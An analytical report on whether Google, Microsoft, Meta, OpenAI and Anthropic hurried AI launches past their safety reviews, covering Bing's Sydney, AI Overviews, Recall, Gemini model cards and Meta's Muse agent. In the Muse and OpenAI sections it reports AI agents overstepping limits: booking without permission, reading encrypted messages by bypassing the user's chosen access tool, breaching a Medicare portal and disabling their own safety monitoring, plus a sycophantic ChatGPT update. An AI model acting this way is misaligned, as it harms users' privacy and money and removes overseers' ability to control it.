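In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new Bing chatbot on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that people had used the chatbot, under the name "Sidney", in November, and that it already had problems like those that later made international news.

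Several accounts, including a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Windows Central and a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, agree that Microsoft skipped the review. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the New Yorker found that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's board about the test.

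Microsoft at first disputed this, telling The New York Times in June 2024 that it had not used OpenAI's models in the Indian tests. It then corrected itself, saying that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

Microsoft's test in India probably posed little danger, so it is better evidence about how Microsoft treated its review process than about harm to users. In 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that companies need to establish reliable safety processes before the technology becomes more powerful.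 NeuronFeed adds that she had seen OpenAI shift its focus from research towards products.

Microsoft presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters on 7 February 2023 (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*). Microsoft said the board had reviewed this version. OpenAI had nevertheless urged Microsoft to move slowly because it expected inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Warren (*OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*).

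The chatbot soon began behaving strangely in long conversations. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft responded within days by limiting users to five questions per chat and 50 per day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, and later relaxed the limits. In March, Microsoft confirmed that users had been talking to an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to Fortune (2023), and opened the chatbot to everyone.

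Fear of losing its main business cannot explain Microsoft's haste, because Bing had only about 3% of the search market. Nadella presented the launch as a challenge to Google, telling the audience, "The race starts today". Later that day, Microsoft executives told financial analysts that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in $2 billion a year, or about 1% of Microsoft's revenue at the time.

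This is the clearest appeal to investors' hopes of growth in any of the launches. But a private company with a chance to take customers from Google would also have wanted to move quickly.

### AI Overviews

Google took more time over its AI search answers. It began testing them with volunteers in May 2023, and people had used them billions of times before Google released them to everyone in the United States, under the current name AI Overviews, at its yearly I/O developer conference on 14 May 2024.

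Within about ten days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes. Google would rely less on satire and users' posts, get better at recognising nonsensical questions, and show AI answers less often where they had not been useful.

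Reid defended Google's testing, which included deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers and trials on a portion of real searches. She said that some of the screenshots were fake, and that answers broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. Even if this rate is right, it doesn't measure accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy. Google's size also matters, since the rate would still allow up to 14 violations a day if AI Overviews appeared on 100 million different queries daily.

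Nobody has published evidence that Google overruled its reviewers here, as it did with Bard. But Google had some warning from the trial. In August 2023, Gizmodo reported that the trial version had listed benefits of slavery and explained how to cook a deadly mushroom. The main doubt is whether Google should have expanded so far in one step, from volunteers in an experiment to every American who used its search engine, with no setting to turn the answers off.

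### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, the day before its developer conference, Build. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of Windows computers going on sale on 18 June.

Security researchers obtained early copies of Microsoft's Recall and quickly found a basic flaw. Recall kept the text from its screenshots in a database on the computer, with no separate encryption once the user had logged in. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that malware could therefore copy a record of almost everything a person had read or typed. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the data automatically.

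Little is known about how Microsoft reviewed Recall internally. But it had not given the feature to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who normally try new versions of Windows first, reportedly to keep the announcement secret. Critics accused Microsoft of putting the new feature ahead of security. Nadella had only recently written to employees, on 3 May, that they should choose security when it conflicted with another priority, including the release of new features. His message followed a US government review board's criticism of the company's security culture.

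On 7 June 2024, Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless users turned it on and would decrypt their data only after they confirmed their identity. Six days later, it removed Recall from the launch. Microsoft rebuilt the feature to process data in an isolated part of the computer's memory and let users uninstall it, then released it to testers in its Insider program in November. While it was still being tested in December, Tom's Hardware found that a filter meant to exclude sensitive information had missed some credit card numbers. Recall became generally available in April 2025, ten months late.

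Microsoft therefore promised Recall too early rather than releasing it too early. It did so partly because Dell, HP, Lenovo and others were about to sell computers with Recall as a main attraction. Investors seem to have cared much less about the date. Microsoft's shares hardly moved the day after it announced the delay, whereas the companies Hendricks and Singhal studied lost an average of about 5% of their value in one sample and 12% in another. If managers hurried because they feared a similar fall, they misjudged how shareholders would react.

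### Model cards from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release "experimental" but extended access to free users of the Gemini app within a week. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on important new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Google had made a similar commitment under a code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments.

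Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, after it had released the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston, who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Bankston thought the delay might mean that Google had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or that it had finished them but had adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

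Releasing the model before finishing its tests would be a failure of safety readiness, while delaying the report as a matter of policy would mainly be a failure to keep a promise about openness. Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a fuller report once for each family of models. An updated version of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), repeats this and says the report would come after general availability. That makes the policy explanation more likely, but a company could have unfinished tests as well as a convenient policy. The policy also weakens the promise, because Google decides how long to call a widely used model a preview.

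Google has published its model cards more promptly since then. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google released the model to paying subscribers. Google released Gemini 3 in November with a model card and safety results, though a comment on the blog thezvi complained that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested it. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February, the same month as the model.

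Gemini 4 had a more gradual release. Google announced the first version, Argon, on 30 September 2026 and initially gave it to approved cybersecurity organisations through its Fairwind Program. It opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Two hours later, it published a post on its approach to the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

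Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It assesses whether people could use the model to make weapons, attack computers or manipulate others, and whether humans could lose control of it. Each of the three misuse assessments includes independent outside testing. Google also examined whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. The tests follow the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, under which Google identifies capabilities that could cause severe harm, checks for them and plans safeguards in advance.

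A long report gives outsiders much more to check than they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it doesn't guarantee that the tests were good. The improvement also fits the extension of Aghion and Stein's model, in which companies under pressure protect the safety work that outsiders can see, so it is less reassuring about the work they can't see.

Google announced a stronger version, Carbon, only 15 days after opening access to Argon. It had not yet released a technical report for Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*), but it again limited access at first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

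### Rivals, conferences and earnings dates

If Google and Microsoft were timing launches to please investors, they would tend to announce products shortly before their quarterly results, so that executives could present them on the earnings call. They would launch close to their competitors' launches if they were racing them. The table compares the dates of eight launches with those of a similar rival product, the nearest conference or company event, and the nearest quarterly results.

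| Launch | Rival product | Company event | Company's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard announced, 6 February 2023 | Bing's chatbot, 1 day later | Search event in Paris, 2 days later | 4 days earlier |
| Bing's chatbot, 7 February 2023 | Bard announced, 1 day earlier | Its own launch event, same day | 14 days earlier |
| Bard opened to the public, 21 March 2023 | GPT-4, 7 days earlier | I/O, 50 days later | 35 days later |
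| AI Overviews, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, 1 day earlier | I/O, same day | 19 days earlier |
| Recall announced, 20 May 2024 | Google's AI products at I/O, 6 days earlier | Build, 1 day later | 25 days earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | OpenAI's image generator, same day | Google Cloud's conference, 15 days later | 30 days later |
| Gemini 4 Argon announced, 30 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, the same month | I/O, over 4 months earlier | 28 days later |
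| Gemini 4 Carbon announced, 28 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, the month before | I/O, over 5 months earlier | Same day |

The launches were on average 19 days from the company's nearest earnings report. Companies report about every 91 days, so random dates would average about 23 days away. There is no sign here that the companies generally timed launches to suit earnings.

Most of the launches came much closer in time to a rival's release, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because AI companies release so many products that almost any date is near one. If competitors launched an important product every two weeks, a random date would be three or four days from the nearest launch on average.

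A short gap between announcements also doesn't show which company was reacting to the other. In 2024, Google announced the date of its I/O conference two months ahead, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before the conference, so OpenAI probably chose its date in response to Google's. Bard's announcement is a better example of Google reacting, since The Information had reported in early January 2023 that Microsoft planned to add ChatGPT to Bing by the end of March. Google and Microsoft both launched their chatbots early because neither could rely on the other to wait, much as Kim and colleagues' model predicts.

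The launches of AI Overviews and Recall fit the conference calendar best. Google's I/O and Microsoft's Build take place every May, and a team that misses one may have to wait a year for an equally large audience. A rush to meet these deadlines would resemble the December rush that Cohen and colleagues found among drug regulators, who have no shareholders. But investors watch the conferences too, so a company could be trying to impress them there instead of on an earnings call.

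Of the eight launches, only Carbon's fell on a results day. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the product about three hours before Alphabet published its results, which *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion* (Li, 2026) covered that afternoon. A company that expected to miss its forecasts would have good reason to give investors better news first. But the timing may be a coincidence, because eight launches on random weekdays would have about a one-in-nine chance of including at least one results day.

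Competition was also a strong motive. Franzen reports that Argon had scored 50 on an index of AI models run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Carbon scored 59 and took first place. Google did not release the model to the general public on the day of the announcement, so even if it chose that day for investors, the timing did not reduce safety.

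### Whether limited releases find faults that tests miss

Both companies have argued that laboratory tests cannot reproduce what the public will do with a new product. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the chatbot's strange behaviour was "impossible to discover in the lab". Google relied on a similar idea when it called Bard an experiment, and some of its staff believed that early feedback would improve the technology faster.

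There is a sound statistical argument for releasing a product to the public to find its faults. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations, fifty testers who each hold 200 conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, but a million conversations with the public would produce it about ten times. A company that limits the number of users and can change the product quickly may learn about the fault while it is still doing little damage.

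AI Overviews support part of this argument. Reid said that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and testers could hardly have thought of every such question. But Google released the feature to the whole United States rather than to a limited group, and volunteers in the trial had already seen dangerous answers.

The argument does not apply to Google's Bard, whose faults were common enough for employees to find before launch. It does not apply to Microsoft's Recall either, because the flaw was in the design and one competent security expert with a copy could find it. Microsoft had also skipped the limited public test it normally runs.

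The Indian test of Bing supports Scott's claim that public use reveals faults, but it undermines his defence of the launch. People in India had encountered the chatbot's odd behaviour in November, more than two months before Microsoft presented it to the world's press. Microsoft either did not notice their complaints or had not fixed the problem by February. After the launch, it took only about ten days to limit the length of conversations.

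The Gemini 4 release comes closest to what the companies describe. Google gave the models to cybersecurity defenders first so they could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers could use the same tool. It promised to collect feedback on Carbon and adjust the safeguards before releasing it more widely. Google then opened Argon and Carbon to more users, each 13 days after announcing it. The identical waits look more like a fixed schedule than decisions based on what the first users found, though with only two cases it could be chance.

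## How did Meta weigh growth against safeguards in its chatbots and agents?

Meta's leaders refused to add parental controls that safety staff wanted for its chatbots in 2024, according to employees' messages later made public in a court case. The messages do not show that growth was the reason. The link to growth is more direct in a problem with Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in September 2026. A Meta employee blamed false messages about bank accounts on prompts meant to keep users engaged, but nothing public shows that Meta knew of this problem before launch.

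### How chatbots and agents can earn money

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so the value of extra time on its apps is roughly the value of the ads it can show in that time. Paul (2026) reports in the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that Meta had revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has more than 3.6 billion users. That is about 20 cents per user per day. Suppose the average user spends an hour a day on Meta's apps, and a chatbot leads 100 million of them to stay ten minutes longer each day. If Meta could show ads in those minutes at its usual rate, it would earn about $1.2 billion more a year, or less than half a percent of its revenue.

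Meta would gain less from its chatbots if people used them instead of scrolling past ads. But conversations can also make its other ads more valuable. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose ads for them in most countries, so someone who asks about hiking may later see ads for boots. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was also training chatbots to message people unprompted after an earlier conversation, and had given contractors documents that listed user retention as a goal.

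Muse can also shop, buy cinema tickets and make appointments. On the October 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg said Muse should stay free for most people and named three ways to earn from it: transaction fees from businesses, subscriptions from heavy users and people who want the most advanced models, and paid tools for companies that use Muse at work. He expected Muse to become highly profitable within a few years if computing kept getting more efficient, according to 凤凰网's *Meta财报炸场，AI助手六周狂揽千万用户* (2026), a Chinese report on the call.

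These sources of income give Meta different incentives. If a business paid a 2% fee on a $50 purchase, Meta would earn $1, about as much as it earns from the average user in five days. Meta therefore earns more when Muse completes more purchases, even if Muse asks fewer questions first. Subscriptions give Meta more reason to be careful, because customers who stop trusting Muse can cancel.

### Parental controls and romantic chatbots

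In early 2024, some of Meta's safety staff objected to chatbots the company was building for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversation. Their messages became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the state's filing, so the evidence about his views comes from other people.

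| Date | Kind of evidence | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Messages by the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, and the global head of safety, Antigone Davis | Both opposed letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors |
| February 2024 | An unnamed employee's account of Zuckerberg's views | Chatbots should not have explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, or pose as minors in romances with adults |
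| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversations for adults |
| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use |
| Not given | Email by Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots, and a public backlash was inevitable |
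| January 2026 | The state's claim in its filing | Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's advice and refused reasonable safeguards |

The messages support only part of the state's claim. Zuckerberg apparently agreed with the safety staff about romances between adults and chatbots posing as minors. Meta spokesman Andy Stone pointed this out and accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents.

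Stone's reply does not address parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision. This is the best evidence that a senior Meta executive overruled a known safety concern, though it is one employee's account of what those leaders said.

The motive is less clear. According to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg wanted to present the policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship", which could be a sincere conviction or a way to defend a commercial decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that he had pressed staff to loosen the chatbots' limits, saying he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. The newspaper's sources were employees, and Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the report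 is accurate, he feared losing users to a new kind of product. That is a growth motive, but it fits concern for the core business better than pressure from shareholders, who could not outvote him.

Meta announced parental controls for these chatbots in October 2025, about 19 months after the employees' exchange. In January 2026 it blocked teenagers from using its AI companions until it had built a new version. Meta could evidently have restricted access earlier, but by the time it did, a backlash in Congress had given it more reason to.

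At the New Mexico trial in February 2026, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about Meta's own chatbot tests. The chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to the Axios report *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. The testers were deliberately trying to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer. Meta replied that these results were why it never launched the product.

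### The chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters revealed the rules that Meta's staff and contractors used when training its chatbots, after obtaining an internal document of more than 200 pages titled *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise the attractiveness of a child as young as eight, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

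The standards also allowed chatbots to fulfil adults' requests for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or for a false story about a living person if the chatbot labelled it as untrue. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a copy of the Reuters article, reports that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

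Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Stone called those passages erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, which he admitted the company had enforced inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office stressed that the company had used the guidelines internally and changed them only because of Reuters.

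The passages could easily have been a mistake in a 200-page document, but they may also have reflected what Meta was building at the time, because the employees' messages from March 2024 mention work on romantic chatbots for under-18s. Either way, several departments had approved the passages. The document is therefore strong evidence that Meta's review failed, but weak evidence about why, because it doesn't show whether anyone objected or whether managers weighed the rule against the chatbots' popularity.

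The rules also left adults at risk. Reuters reported that same month on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired by a stroke. One of Meta's chatbots repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and later died. Meta's standards did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings in person.

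### Automated risk reviews

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta would soon use software for up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, teams had needed approval from human reviewers to release a feature. The reviewers looked for risks to privacy, young people and society. Under the new system, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

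Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. But NPR reported that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The safety of this process depends on how well Meta sorts the cases. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed features carry a serious risk. If the system sends 18 of them to human reviewers, two go ahead without review by anyone outside the team. Human reviewers also miss problems, and they may do better work with 100 cases than with 1,000.

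The change was clearly meant to help Meta release features faster. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that employees judged mainly on other things will neglect privacy. But speeding up a process is not the same as overruling a known concern, and NPR's report does not connect the new system to a particular accident.

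Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, after automating much of the work. A year later its whole workforce was 15% smaller, while its capital spending had risen sharply. This fits the earlier argument that a company under pressure over both growth and earnings will save on staff while it buys chips, although the figure doesn't show how many of the lost jobs were in safety.

### What Meta published about Muse

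Meta limited its AI agent Muse to people aged 18 and over when it launched on 8 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). This was a more cautious start than Meta had made with its chatbots, which had been open to teenagers.

The company explained Muse's security design on the same day. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, in a closed-off section where it never sees the user's real passwords. All its contact with the outside world passes through Sentinel, a separate program that the agent cannot override. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that someone may attack the agent through the data it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an email. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, adds that Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026 and that outside security researchers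 had tested it privately.

Also on launch day, Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone, offering up to $300,000 to people who report security flaws. The offer is a fairly credible sign of effort, because a company that expected outsiders to find serious flaws easily would risk a lot of money and embarrassment by making it. Sheasha wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

Meta also publishes the results of tests on the models behind its products. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* promised that the company would release safety reports and explain its deployment decisions. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers an earlier model in the same family. Testers judged that the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology probably reached the company's "high risk" level before safeguards. Meta released the model after concluding that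 the safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

These tests follow Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which focuses on catastrophes involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model could pass every test and still read a user's private messages or book the wrong holiday. An agent is far more likely to fail in these everyday ways than to cause a catastrophe, and users learn more about such failures from other people's experience than from the reports.

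### What staff and outside testers found

Reports of such faults began within three weeks. A man who had asked Muse to handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace said it had agreed a price, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that someone was coming. Meta investigated, but Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the man might have authorised these steps without understanding what he was allowing. In November, an outside tester found that Muse encouraged sexual roleplay in which it posed as real people, according to Cole (2026) in *'No One Is Like This'*.

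The most extensive evidence comes from Meta's staff. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts and showing them other people's data. Reuters could not establish whether it was doing that or making the information up.

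In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse had built-in prompts to engage users between sessions and appeared to be inventing messages in response. The invented messages tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. If he was right, a feature meant to bring users back directly caused a safety problem.

His explanation came two months after launch, however, and there is no sign that anyone had warned of the problem and lost the argument. Meta told Reuters that many of the messages were inventions and that it had already dealt with them. A spokesperson also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public and that their testing is meant to find such faults, according to Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*

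Muse's access to private messages is harder to explain as a temporary fault. One employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. Reuters reproduced the access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools intended for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed the "Connector" tool, Meta's usual way for users to choose which services Muse can reach. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

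Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That conflicts with one employee's earlier finding that the Android permission was switched on by default. Even users who agree to share notifications may not realise that this includes the text of encrypted messages. Employees had reported the problem, but it was still there when Reuters ran its tests. Meta appears to have left a known concern unresolved, although it seems to regard the access as part of how Muse works.

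Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they want customers' trust and fear legal trouble. Legal trouble can be expensive, as Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states in 2026 showed. But Muse's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, so the cost of an unwanted booking falls first on the user.

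Trust may be the stronger incentive. Ma reports that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site and that JPMorgan Chase won't let AI agents act for its customers. Every business that shuts Muse out reduces the transaction fees Meta could earn.

### Muse Wonder and the shortage of computing power

Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October, about five weeks after the agent. It went first to software developers and subscribers to Meta's coding product, and was due to reach paying users of the Muse agent later. *Muse Wonder* (2026), the launch announcement, linked to a report on the model's evaluations, so outsiders did not have to wait for one as they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

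Two of the model's main selling points could make the agent's existing problems worse. Meta trained it to remember details about users between conversations, which gives it more private information to reveal at the wrong moment. Meta also trained it to keep pursuing a goal by "working through blockers", which is useful when the blocker is a broken web page, but not when it is a permission the user meant to withhold. The model is supposed to check with the user before important actions, but this safeguard depends on it recognising which actions are important.

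By the October earnings call, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used Muse in its first six weeks. Meta had promoted it heavily on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so how many people return is better evidence of demand than the total. About a quarter of those with accounts return each day, or about 2.5 million people if all 10 million set one up. The prompts that make Muse contact people between sessions are designed to raise that share, so it is an imperfect measure too.

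Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide partly because agents need a great deal of computing power. If the company had only wanted a large user number for its earnings call, it could have opened a cheaper, weaker version to everyone. But unlike a safety standard, the limit on computing power will ease as Meta's new data centres open, whether or not the company has fixed the faults its employees reported.

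## Are mature companies less careful than young AI companies?

Mature companies are not consistently less careful than young ones. In the main published ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Meta and usually higher than Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. But Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which is also young, scores lower than all four. And not all mature companies have rushed to release AI products. Apple postponed a new version of its voice assistant Siri, and Amazon took more than two years to release a rebuilt Alexa.

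Comparing mature and young companies can test the effect of maturity, but it is a poor test of growth pressure, because investors in young companies have priced in growth too. In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, about 27 times its annualized revenue. Alphabet was then worth about ten times its revenue. Like mature companies, young ones pay their staff partly in shares. They differ mainly in having more room to grow and no dominant business to protect.

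### What the ratings measure

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities, harm already done, governance and openness. They used public documents and, for five of the companies, answers to a survey.

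*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated only companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks. It scored 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike the institute, it included Microsoft and Amazon.

| Company | Kind | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | Stelling and colleagues, written policy |
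|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Young | 2.66 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | Young | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| xAI | Young | 0.65 | D− | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Mature | 2.01 | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | Mature | 1.32 | D+ | 21% |
| Microsoft | Mature | Not rated | Not rated | 18% |
| Amazon | Mature | Not rated | Not rated | 18% |

On the institute's scale, the three young companies in the table average 1.86 and the two mature ones 1.67. Including the Chinese and European companies reverses the order. The six young companies then average 1.21, because of low scores for DeepSeek and Mistral, and the three mature ones, now including Alibaba Cloud, average 1.40. The pattern is similar for written policies, where the three young companies average 28% and the four mature ones 19%, but adding two smaller young companies, Cohere and Magic, lowers the young average to 20%. Young companies have both the highest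 and lowest scores in each rating, so a company's age is a poor guide to its score.

Risk assessment is the area closest to safety readiness because it covers the tests a company runs before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for it. Google fell behind mainly on its safety framework and governance. The institute found it unclear whether anyone at Google could stop a launch without top executives' agreement. This is relevant to Bard, which senior leaders launched despite their reviewers' objections. But OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their safety advisers.

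Both ratings depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Two of its 37 indicators also reward companies for answering its survey and endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised. Stelling and colleagues took policies at face value, although they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results. If the earlier extension of Aghion and Stein's model is right, companies under pressure will mostly cut safety work that outsiders can't see. These ratings would miss such cuts at both young and mature companies.

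Google DeepMind scored 21% on an older scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025), ahead of OpenAI at 17% and Meta at 5%. Google's rank differs across the three ratings, but Anthropic is first in all of them, and xAI is last or joint last among the companies in the table.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that rates models instead of companies. The index measures how reliably a model refuses clearly harmful requests, even when someone uses common tricks to get around its safeguards, while still answering harmless requests on similar subjects. These ratings can help a business choose a model, but they are weak evidence of whether a company is acting hastily. The index also does not cover manipulation or privacy.

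### OpenAI under pressure

OpenAI has hurried even though its shares are not publicly traded. The Washington Post reported that the company gave its safety team about a week to test GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

A failure the following year is better documented because OpenAI explained it publicly. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and people in a trial seemed to like it. Managers trusted what they could measure over a concern they could not quantify, which is the kind of mistake Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument predicts, and it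 did not take pressure from a stock market to produce it.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

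These cases suggest that OpenAI gave its agents more freedom than it could safely supervise. But comparing companies by the number of known cases would be unfair, because those that disclose more would look worse. OpenAI published these cases itself, whereas the public learned about many of the faults in Meta's Muse from internal posts that reached Reuters.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made safety its stated purpose. In 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

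The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes some commitments that apply only if competitors act similarly. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

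Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in an accompanying post. Its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards it could need later, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

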